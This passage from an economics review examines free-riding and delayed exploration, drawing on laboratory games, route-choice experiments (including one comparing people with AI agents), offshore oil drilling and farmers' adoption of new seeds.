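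If players thought only about the first period, that would explain some of the missing exploration, since in that period the urn looks worth 50 cents less than the safe option. But $8 players did use what they learned, and became much more likely to choose the urn in the second period after seeing two red balls, when it becomes the better choice. Players were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the urn in the second period if they had chosen it in the first, whatever they had seen.

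The published version of *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016) attributes the lack of exploration to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, not to a dislike of risk. Slight pessimism would be enough, since an $8 player who expected an average of 46 red balls instead of 50, with about the same uncertainty, would do best never to explore. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that players could hold such beliefs because the researchers had not given them a starting probability.

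### Telling free-riding from faster learning

People also tend to explore too little when they have no partner to rely on, so exploring less than theory predicts is not enough to show free-riding. Researchers need to know how much the same kind of player would explore without useful information from others.

Hoelzemann and Klein made this comparison in their experiment. In it, 100 students played the slot-machine game in 20 pairs and 20 groups of three, with the payoffs and starting belief of the earlier example. Players could switch at any time, and their screens showed everyone's choices and prizes.

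In half the groups, the partners' risky options were either all good or all bad, so each player could learn from the others. In the control groups, each player's option was good or bad independently of the others', so a partner's results were useless. Each group played six games, lasting 32 to 230 seconds. Hoelzemann and Klein generated the random events in advance and used the same ones in both conditions, so differences in luck would not distort the comparison.

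Players who could learn from one another explored less. Before the first success, they spent 59% of their time on the risky option in pairs and 54% in groups of three, compared with 82% and 84% in the control groups. This doesn't show that they were free-riding, because partners who pool their results also learn faster. Two players who explore together without success reach the lone player's cut-off of 0.233 after about 60 seconds, while one player needs 119 seconds. After 80 seconds without a success, both partners should therefore have stopped even if neither had been free-riding.

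Faster learning could account for the whole difference. In the best equilibrium when players can punish one another for resting, all partners explore together until their belief falls to 0.233 and then stop. Given the random events in these six games, pairs who did this would have spent 61% of their time exploring and groups of three 52%, very close to what Hoelzemann and Klein observed.

To separate the two explanations, Hoelzemann and Klein compared players at the same belief, concentrating on beliefs between 0.233 and 0.343 for pairs and between 0.233 and 0.361 for groups of three. At these beliefs, a lone player should still explore, and so should everyone in the best equilibrium with punishments. But if players respond only to the current belief, at least one should not explore. The efficient cut-offs, 0.164 for pairs and 0.127 for groups of three, are below these ranges and do not affect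 the comparison.

| | Pairs who could learn from each other | Pairs in the control | Threes who could learn from each other | Threes in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring at optimistic beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time spent exploring where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Players who kept to a single cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
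| Switches per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

In the range where theory predicts free-riding, players who could learn from partners explored 51% of the time, while control players, who could not, explored 78% of the time. Faster learning cannot explain this difference, because the players compared should hold similar beliefs. For pairs, theory predicts 50%, with one partner exploring while the other rests. The close match may be partly a coincidence, since the control players should have explored all the time and fell short by 22 percentage points.

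### Too little exploration at optimistic beliefs

Players who could learn from one another explored much less even at the beliefs in the table's first row, which makes these results harder to interpret. At these beliefs, above 0.358 for pairs and 0.374 for groups of three, a self-interested player should explore whatever the others do. At the starting belief of 0.5, for example, the risky option yields an average of 12.5 points per second, so a player who doesn't explore gives up 2.5 points per second as well as information.

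Most of the difference between the two conditions was therefore already present at optimistic beliefs, where players could not benefit from free-riding. In pairs, the gap was 22 percentage points at those beliefs and 27 in the range where theory predicts free-riding. In groups of three, it was 30 points and 27. Hoelzemann and Klein tested whether exploration fell more between the two ranges when players could learn from partners. It did in pairs (*p* = 0.04), but they found no evidence that it did in groups of three (*p* = 0.51).

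Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have meant to free-ride at the right beliefs but misjudged when they had reached them. Players had to estimate the belief themselves, because the experimenters did not display it, to avoid nudging them towards particular choices. Another possibility is that players saw exploration as a chore to share from the start, even while it was still the better-paid option. In either case, sharing results reduced exploration, but only the data from pairs give some evidence that the reduction was larger where, in theory, players gain by resting.

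Players also explored when they should have stopped. Two of the games lasted long enough for beliefs to fall below 0.233 in both conditions. In the longer of the two, control players still explored 66% of the time in pairs and 76% in threes. Players who could learn from one another were the only ones whose exploring could help others, but they explored less, 51% of the time in pairs and 33% in threes. Hoelzemann and Klein take this as evidence that players were not exploring for the good of the group.

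People therefore respond to falling beliefs much more gradually than theory predicts. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) reports that groups in an experiment by Kwon (2020) kept exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than theory predicts, and this gradual response may also explain that result. This persistence need not be a response to having partners, since the control players in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment persisted even longer.

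### One explorer at a time

Hoelzemann and Klein also measured how often exactly one player was exploring before anyone in the group had succeeded. This happened 63% of the time in pairs who could learn from each other, compared with 20% in the control. In groups of three, it happened 50% of the time, compared with 8% in the control.

If players explored independently, exactly one would sometimes be exploring by chance. In pairs where each player explored 59% of the time, this would happen about 48% of the time. In groups of three where each explored 54% of the time, it would happen 34% of the time. The actual figures are well above these, which suggests that partners tended to avoid exploring at the same moment.

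The players also seem to have swapped roles. Those who could learn from partners switched options two or three times per game on average, while control players switched less than once. Most control players started on the risky option and, if they left it, did not return before a success resolved the uncertainty. Fewer than a third of the players with partners behaved this way. Their switching resembles the equilibria in which players respond only to the current belief and must change roles, unlike the best equilibrium, in which everyone explores and stops together.

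Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that taking turns may simply have appealed to the players, who did not need to calculate an equilibrium to behave this way. Pairs came closer to the predicted pattern than groups of three, perhaps because three people find it harder to arrange turns without talking.

Players who could learn from one another also earned more. Pairs averaged 1,236 points per game, compared with 1,031 in the control, and threes averaged 1,420, compared with 981. The difference for pairs was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07). Eye tracking showed that players in pairs directed 61% of their looks at their own results when their partner's results were informative and 87% when they were not. This supports the idea that players understood what they could learn from their partners.

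However, they had little financial reason to coordinate better. In theory, partners who took turns would expect to earn only about 10 points (10 Australian cents) less per game than partners in the best equilibrium, and each player received the earnings from only one of the six games. Larger stakes might lead people to explore together more often, or to free-ride more carefully.

### When a failed search encourages a partner

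Hoelzemann and Klein's game should have no encouragement effect, because one success removes all uncertainty. In *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2019) designed a game in which exploring should encourage a partner, but for a different reason than the one Bolton and Harris identified.

In the game, a treasure lies in one of four places. The first player can search one place at a cost of 300 points. The second player sees the result and can then search one place at a cost of 200. If either finds the treasure, both receive its full value. A failed search raises the chance of finding the treasure in each remaining place from one quarter to one third.

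Suppose the treasure is worth 700 points. If the first player doesn't search, the second can expect to gain 175 points from a search that costs 200, and so doesn't search either. If the first player searches and fails, the second player's expected gain rises to 233 points, and the second player searches too. The first player therefore pays for one search but gets two chances at the treasure. Together, the two chances are worth 350 points, more than the 300 that the first search costs.

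A more valuable treasure can make the first player less willing to search. At 1,000 points, the second player will search anyway, so the first player's search adds only its own expected value of 250 points, and the first player free-rides. At 1,300 points, the first player's search alone is worth 325 points, so once again both players search.

Von Essen and colleagues compared the treasure game with a game that had no uncertainty. Each contribution cost the same as a search but was certain to give both players a quarter of the treasure's value. With a treasure of 700 points, a contribution gives each player 175 points, which is less than it costs, so neither player contributes if both are self-interested, and the first player cannot affect the second's decision. The theory's predictions differ across four ranges of treasure size. Averaged equally over one size from each range, it predicts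 1.125 searches in the treasure game and 0.75 contributions in the game without uncertainty.

The results, based on 13,760 decisions, broadly supported the theory. People contributed more in total when they had to search for the treasure, and von Essen and colleagues found strong evidence that a first search encouraged a second. The model that best explained the choices allowed for mistakes and for concern about the other player's earnings. In that model, a search by the first player encourages the second player to search at every treasure size.

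People often return favours, so a second player might search just because the first one did, without having learned anything. The comparison game controls for this. Players can return favours in both games, so von Essen and colleagues attribute the extra contributions in the treasure game to information.

These results don't carry over directly to a single risky road, where a bad trip lowers everyone's belief that the road is good and makes others less willing to try it. They would be more relevant if drivers knew that exactly one of four side streets was open. The experiment also doesn't test the original encouragement effect, in which good but inconclusive news brings others back to the same option. Hoelzemann and Klein name this as a question for future experiments.

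### Working harder when a partner can see

In Brütt's experiment, players again shared the reward from a success, but a failure was evidence that their project was bad. Online, 384 students played 30 rounds, with a new partner each round. In each round, a pair had two chances to succeed at a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each player chose an effort between 0% and 100%, and the chance of success in a good project was the average of the two efforts. A success gave both players €13. Full effort cost a player €2 and half effort cost 50 cents, because the cost rose with the square of the effort.

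Brütt varied whether partners could see each other's effort after the first stage. In theory, players should put in less effort when it is visible, to keep their partners optimistic if the first stage fails. If both put in 10% and fail, their belief that the project is good falls only from 50% to 47%. If both put in 71% and fail, it falls to about 22%, and they will do little in the second stage. When effort is hidden, working harder than the partner expects cannot discourage the partner.

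Other players worked on separate projects, and whether one project was good did not depend on whether the other was. They still shared the reward from a success, but neither player could learn anything about their own project from the other's failure.

| Projects | Partner's effort | Predicted first-stage effort | Observed first-stage effort | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint project | Hidden | 34% | 61% | 100% |
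| One joint project | Visible | 10% | 71% | 100% |
| Separate projects | Hidden | 47% | 50% | 74% |
| Separate projects | Visible | 50% | 57% | 74% |

Players on joint projects explored far more than theory predicts. They also explored about 10 percentage points more when their partners could see them, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference was of borderline statistical significance over all 30 rounds (*p* = 0.06) and slightly clearer in the last 15 (*p* = 0.05).

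When effort was visible, players became more pessimistic after a failure if their partner had worked hard, and they tried less in the second stage when they were more pessimistic. They expected their partners to react in the same way, so they understood that working hard and failing could discourage a partner. Yet they did not hold back in the first stage.

Short-sightedness offers a partial explanation. A player who cared only about the first stage would put in 81% effort. Looking ahead lowers the best effort, because a success in the second stage is worth just as much and players can leave some of the work until then. But in the urn experiment, looking ahead gives players a reason to explore. People who give the future too little weight would therefore explore too little in Boyce and colleagues' game and too much in Brütt's, as participants did.

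Short-sightedness alone does not explain why effort was higher when partners could see it. Brütt found no convincing evidence that players directly rewarded a partner's hard work. She suggests that players tried to lead by example and set a norm of high effort, and that seeing a partner's effort or sharing a project made them feel more like members of a team.

Drivers may feel less like a team than the players in Brütt's experiment. Those players each received €13 when their partner succeeded, whereas a driver who discovers a better route loses part of the reward when others start using it. The experiment shows that people can overcome much of the temptation to free-ride when they share the reward, but it doesn't show whether they would when they compete for it.

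### Choosing between congested roads

Experiments on route choice include this competition but usually leave out the unknown road. Some test how many drivers should receive traffic information. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, informing everyone did harm at first but helped in the long run. The experiment also had a condition, called "Partial" in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025), in which informed and uninformed players used the same roads.

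Here, nobody has to explore, and only some players are informed so that everyone doesn't react to the same news at once. A planner might instead use partial information to reward an experimenter. Short experiments can mislead because the results changed over time, and a researcher who had stopped early would have concluded that informing everyone was harmful. Models in which people judge each road by a few remembered trips captured several patterns in the data, especially how players switched between roads.

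Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied how people and AI agents respond to the same traffic messages. Drivers chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

Twelve groups of 20 people each played 40 rounds, and players earned larger bonuses for shorter trips. Half of the groups saw both roads' travel times from the day before. The others saw a tip naming the less crowded road, with a warning that many drivers might switch to it. The average trip took about 62 minutes in both cases, the same as if everyone had chosen a road by tossing a coin.

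The groups stayed balanced even though individuals behaved differently from one another. Some people usually took the road that had been less crowded, while others usually avoided it because they expected many others to take it. People who followed the tip more often in the first half of the game also tended to do so in the second.

Groups of AI agents behaved very differently. Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents, all using OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 mini. With the tip alone, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but agents rarely switched, even after 100 rounds.

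The result depended on the model and its settings. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for those using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, the average with the warning was 70 to 75 minutes. But when agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, reasoned at the default setting, they crowded onto one road even without the warning.

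In 24 further groups, people and GPT-5.4 mini agents shared the roads, and all of them saw the tip and the warning.

| AI agents among the 20 drivers | Average trip, people (minutes) | Average trip, agents (minutes) | Average trip, whole group (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, even though they misjudged how many agents there were. On average, they estimated that between 63% and 69% of the drivers were agents, whether the true figure was 25% or 75%.

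Both roads followed the same known formula, so there was nothing to discover about either. The agents' stated reasons suggest that they avoided the emptier road because they expected too many others to take it, not because they were waiting for someone else to explore it, as free-riders would. An observer who saw only the traffic could not tell these two motives apart.

Real people may settle who explores first more easily than the theory's identical drivers, because they differ in stable ways. However, the experiment does not show whether the people who take the emptier road would also be the first to try an unknown one.

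### Exploration and congestion together

A search found no laboratory experiment in which players had to discover the quality of a shared road and then crowded it if it proved good. Two route-choice experiments come close. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) used two congested routes whose conditions varied, and found that giving people information about the conditions increased their travel costs. But participants received this information before they set out, so they didn't have to explore to get it. *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network* examined how telling people the travel times on routes they had not taken affected their repeated choices in a network with random incidents. With this feedback, people can learn about a route without using it, so they have much less reason to explore.

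A combined experiment could vary both whether results are public and whether traffic slows the roads. It could test the two-road model's prediction that, at a belief of 0.54, publishing the result stops exploration if traffic slows the roads, but not if it slows neither road.

Experimenters would need to compare their conditions with one another, not just with the predicted numbers. In the experiments on volunteering, people in large groups volunteered far more often than theory predicts, and in Hoelzemann and Klein's control groups, even players with nothing to learn from others departed from the predictions. If drivers also explore more often than predicted, several could explore at once, which would delay them all.

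## Evidence from oil fields and farms

In the laboratory, Hoelzemann and Klein could pair some players with partners whose results were useful and others with partners whose results were not. Field researchers can't do that with oil companies or farmers, so they look for a similar comparison in records of what people did. Oil and farming suit the question because tests are expensive and neighbours can learn from them. A company that drills an exploratory well learns something about the rock under nearby tracts as well as its own, and a farmer who sows a new seed shows the rest of the village how it grows.

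### Why neighbours may act alike without learning

Similar timing is weak evidence that farmers or oil companies learned from each other. If two neighbouring farmers start growing a new crop in the same year, one may have learned from the other, but they also share soil, weather and prices, so cheaper seed could have persuaded them both. Friends may also be alike in other ways, such as how readily they take risks. Two oil companies with leases over the same rock formation may both drill early just because the formation looks promising.

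Even good evidence that people learn from their neighbours does not show that they free-ride. A farmer who plants a new seed because a neighbour had a good harvest with it last year is learning, but one who holds off because the neighbour plans to try it next year is free-riding. The most useful comparisons are between cases where shared conditions would make people act sooner but the hope of free information would make them wait.

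### Waiting out a five-year lease

In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. Before an auction, companies had only seismic surveys to help them judge a tract. The winner had to begin exploring the tract within five years or lose the lease. Drilling an unproductive tract cost about $1.5 million on average (in 1972 dollars), and only about half of the explored tracts produced oil or gas worth selling. Companies let 24% of the leases expire without drilling.

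Hendricks and Porter model the delay as a war of attrition, a game in which each player would rather the other moved first, although waiting is costly for both. Two companies hold one lease each. Let *V* be what a company expects to earn by drilling now, and *W* what it expects to earn if it can see the neighbour's result before deciding. Let δ be the weight on the next quarter relative to this one. If the neighbour drills with probability *q* each quarter, drilling and waiting are equally good when

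*V* = δ[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*V*], or *q* = (1 − δ)*V* / (δ(*W* − *V*)).

Hendricks and Porter put *V* at $3.65 million and δ at 0.99, based on the average lease. Waiting one quarter in vain therefore costs a company only about $37,000, while seeing the neighbour's result first saves it about $750,000, the cost of a well times the 50% chance that it would be dry. So each company drills with a probability of only about 5% per quarter. There is a 15% chance that neither has drilled by the start of the last quarter, in which case both drill at once because they have nothing left to wait for. A single owner of both leases would drill one immediately and decide about the other a quarter later.

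The $750,000 saving is based on the assumption that a dry well next door means the company's own tract is dry too. If the neighbour's result saved only half as much, each company would have about a 10% chance of drilling each quarter, and the chance that both waited until the last quarter would fall to 2%. The model is therefore a better guide to the pattern of drilling over the lease than to the exact amount of delay.

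The table shows that pattern in the actual leases. It takes the leases still undrilled at the start of each year and gives the share that companies began drilling during that year. Each "area" is the group of leases in one district that the government sold in the same year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with up to 10 leases | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
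| Areas with more than 20 leases | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

The rates in years three and four amount to about 4% or 5% per quarter, close to the model's prediction. Differences between tracts can explain why drilling slowed at first, since companies drilled the most promising tracts early, but they cannot explain why it picked up again in the fifth year and peaked in the last quarter.

Companies that had put off drilling for other reasons, such as a shortage of rigs or the hope of a higher oil price, would also rush to drill before a deadline. Hendricks and Porter note that real oil and gas prices hardly changed during most of the period. They also argue that companies with a joint plan would have finished sooner in areas with few leases, but the pattern was much the same in small and large areas.

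They acknowledge that companies may have coordinated in the smallest areas, because drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65% of the areas with up to ten leases. But this could have happened without coordination, because these areas had so few leases. Companies began drilling on 12% of the leases in those areas during the fifth year. If each lease independently had a 12% chance of being drilled that year, an area of average size, with about four leases, would have seen no new drilling about 60% of the time.

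The bids give better evidence of free-riding than the deadline does. Early in the lease, companies were less likely to drill when the bids on neighbouring leases were high, after allowing for their own bid. High bids nearby should have made them more willing to drill, because they mean that other companies think the area is promising, and neighbouring leases share geology. Hendricks and Porter suggest that these companies expected their neighbours to drill soon. By the last year, when waiting could no longer help, the relationship had turned positive, though it was not statistically significant.

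Companies also seem to have learned from the wells around them. A company's bid was a good predictor of its drilling in the first year but a weaker one later, when the company relied more on local results. Oddly, companies responded more to the number of wells their neighbours had drilled than to the number that had found oil, perhaps because they could see a drilling rig before they heard about a discovery. The areas may also have differed in ways that the data do not capture, in which case shared geology explains some of the apparent learning.

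The companies could have avoided the delay by agreeing who would drill first. Hendricks and Porter explain that companies interpret seismic data differently, which makes it hard to agree on fair shares, and that a company that reveals its interpretation may lose an advantage in later auctions. *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) shows that companies tend to drill too little when an area looks poor and too much when it looks rich. In theory, bargaining can correct the underdrilling if someone clearly owns the information, but it can't correct the overdrilling, because companies have a reason to hide what they know.

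### What waiting cost in the North Sea

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) studies exploration in the British part of the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government licensed blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and usually chose among applicants without an auction. Most licences required little drilling, and a company could keep the results of a well confidential for about five years.

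About 20% of wells found oil, and a success on one block suggested that blocks up to two away were more likely to hold oil too. To separate learning from shared conditions, Hodgson compared each block with itself over time and removed the effects of anything that affected all of a company's blocks in the same month, such as the price of oil. Companies drilled more after a successful well nearby and less after a failure. They responded 20% to 50% as strongly to a rival's well as to one of their own, and their response to rivals' wells was stronger after the legal confidentiality period ended. Shared geology would not explain that increase.

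Free-riding makes sense only if companies value information. Companies in the North Sea seem to have valued it, since they were more likely to drill where the outcome was more uncertain. However, Hodgson cites Covert (2015), which found that companies did not actively experiment with fracking techniques when they were unsure which worked best, although Steck (2018) found significant free-riding over the same technology.

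Two findings suggest that North Sea companies were waiting for one another to explore. A company was more likely to explore a block when it also held more of the blocks around it, though this may be because companies collected licences where they expected oil. Exploration also fell after licensing rounds in which rivals gained more blocks nearby, even when the company's own holdings were the same. A rival's new licence does not make a block's geology worse, so this resembles the finding about neighbours' bids in the Gulf. Hodgson notes that an ideal test would also control for which licences each company had applied for, but those data are not available.

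To estimate how much the waiting cost, Hodgson built a model in which a company sees each rival's confidential result with probability α. Nobody knows which results leaked, but a company can't respond to a result it never saw, so α can be estimated by comparing how strongly companies respond to rivals' results and to their own. The estimate is 0.64. For example, if a success instead of a failure at a company's own well changes its chance of drilling further by 10 percentage points, the same difference at a rival's well changes it by 6.4 points on average. This estimate assumes that companies treat a rival's result, once they know it, exactly like their own. If they trusted their own wells more, the true rate of leakage would be higher.

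The model makes it possible to change one incentive at a time. The table gives simulated outcomes up to 1990. Surplus is company and government revenue minus costs, discounted to 1964.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus (billions of 2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 5.35 |
| Companies have no reason to wait for rivals | 1,675 | 56 | 9.27 |
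| Companies see all results but do not adjust their drilling plans | 1,574 | 39 | 6.96 |
| Companies see all results and adjust their plans | 1,557 | 37 | 4.72 |
| Companies share results and maximize joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 13.02 |

In the second row, each company believes that its rivals will never drill again and that no confidential result will ever become public. It still learns from rivals' past wells but has no reason to wait for new results. Exploration then happens about a year and a half earlier, and surplus rises by 73%, or by 52% without discounting. That rise is about half of what full cooperation would achieve. No government could adopt this scenario as a policy, because it depends on companies holding false beliefs.

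Sharing every result would raise surplus by 30% if companies kept to their old plans. But once companies know they will see every result, they have more reason to wait, and surplus falls below its original level. On the roads, publishing a discovery discourages exploration because other drivers crowd the new route, but in this model companies hold back only because they can learn from others' results without exploring themselves.

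Hodgson also simulated different confidentiality periods. Longer periods led companies to drill more wells, while shorter ones made each well more useful. Surplus was highest, at $6.85 billion, with no confidentiality, and a period of seven and a half years also gave a higher surplus than the actual five. However, the result for no confidentiality is hard to reconcile with the fourth row of the table. In both simulations, every company sees all results immediately and adjusts its plans, yet surplus is 28% above its original level with no confidentiality and 12% below it in the fourth row. The best confidentiality period is therefore uncertain even within the model.

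A simpler policy is to give each company blocks that lie closer together. In the simulation, this raised the average number of neighbouring blocks with the same owner from 1.64 to 2.01. Companies developed 14% more blocks and surplus rose by 4%. A company with adjoining blocks has less reason to wait for its rivals and learns more from its own wells, so this policy avoids the trade-off between secrecy and sharing.

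### New seeds and new crops

Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, followed a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households as high-yielding seeds became available during the Green Revolution. Many farmers did not adopt the new seeds because they did not know how to manage them. This obstacle shrank with experience, and farmers' profits from the seeds rose with both their own and their neighbours' experience. But farmers did not fully consider the village's gains from learning when they decided whether to plant. A subsidy for the first growers could correct for this, much like a payment to the driver who tests a road.

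Profits are more informative than adoption dates because they show whether farmers were getting better at growing the crop, though a good rainy season could also raise everyone's profits. The clearest sign of free-riding is Foster and Rosenzweig's finding that farmers with richer neighbours were more likely to delay and watch those neighbours experiment, as reported in *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?*, a later study of hybrid rice in the Indian state of Bihar. If good soil had made a whole neighbourhood rich, we would expect its farmers to adopt early, not late. But rich neighbours may have caused delay in some other way, such as by buying up scarce fertilizer.

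Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, compared farmers' decisions to grow a new crop with those of their family and friends. An additional grower in a farmer's network made the farmer more likely to adopt the crop when few others in the network grew it, but less likely when many already did. The Bihar study describes the second effect as strategic delay, because a farmer with many friends growing the crop can expect plenty of free information soon.

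If farmers were responding only to shared soil and prices, adoption should keep rising with the number of adopters in their network, and if they had learned all there was to know, it should level off, so neither explains why it fell. Bandiera and Rasul also found that decisions were more closely related among family and friends than among people of the same religion, and that farmers who knew more about the crop were less sensitive to what others did. Both findings are consistent with farmers influencing each other through information. But people choose their friends, so farmers with many adopters in their network may differ from those with few in ways that also affect adoption.

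### Where a discovery brings rivals

An oil lease is exclusive, so neighbours who hear of a discovery can drill their own tracts but not the discoverer's. Most discoveries therefore don't attract a crowd the way a good road does. In this respect, oil exploration is closer to the economists' slot machines than to the two roads.

The exception is a reservoir that lies under more than one tract. Lin (2011), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, distinguishes the positive information externality between neighbouring companies from a negative extraction externality, which arises because oil that one company pumps is no longer available to the other. A neighbour's pumping reduces what the discoverer can keep, as traffic does on a good road. But it also gives companies a reason not to wait, because a neighbour may pump the oil first, whereas a driver who arrives late can still use the good road.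 A shared reservoir can therefore speed up exploration as well as discourage it.

Companies can remove this rivalry by splitting the revenue from a shared reservoir by a fixed rule, such as in proportion to the area each holds above it. They did so on 383 of the 2,255 tracts in the Gulf. British regulations require such a split, and Hodgson's model leaves out shared reservoirs. Its estimates therefore measure the loss from free-riding on information, without any effect similar to congestion.

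Competition for future licences is a closer parallel to the roads. Hodgson suggests that companies seldom trade well results because the data could help them win licences later. A company then has a reason to keep quiet, like a driver who has found a good road. But the company is better protected than the driver because it keeps the tract where it made the discovery.

A seed grows equally well however many farmers use it, but the farmers may still be rivals if their harvests compete for the same buyers. If a larger harvest lowered the price, adoption would also fall off when many of a farmer's friends grew the crop, as it did in Mozambique. The behaviour of well-informed farmers is some evidence against this explanation, since a low price would hurt them as much as anyone else.

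### First movers, turns and untried roads

The field studies support the laboratory finding that people delay when they can learn from others, but they offer less support for a lone first mover. In the larger Gulf areas, which averaged about thirty leases each, companies began drilling on nine or ten in the first year. This does not contradict the two-road model, in which the risky road currently looks worse than the safe one. Many leases, by contrast, were promising enough that their owners had little to gain by waiting.

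Differences between players may still determine who goes first. A company with many leases in an area can apply what it learns from one well to the rest, so in theory it should drill sooner. Hendricks and Porter found more drilling in the first year where a few companies held most of the leases, but the estimate was not statistically significant. The rich farmers in India are a better example. They had less to lose, like the low-cost volunteers in the laboratory, and their neighbours seem to have counted on them to go first.

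Neither oil study tests whether companies took turns. Researchers would have to follow the same companies across areas to see whether one that drilled first in one area waited in another. The war of attrition has equilibria in which companies drill in an agreed order without delay, but the rush to drill at the end of the leases suggests that most companies did not coordinate in this way.

None of these studies uses records from a navigation service, so they provide no direct evidence of who tries an untested road first. Waze's president admitted that the company sometimes recommended routes it lacked information about, which shows that a service can lead drivers to experiment. The admission does not show who would have taken those routes without the recommendation, or whether other drivers were waiting for the result.

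A service could test whether drivers are waiting for others to explore by randomly varying whether it promises them reports from the first people to try a route. Without that promise, drivers who had been waiting for reports should explore more, while drivers who had never considered another route should carry on as before. The service could also vary how many others it sends to a road that proves good, to see whether the prospect of traffic discourages the first driver.
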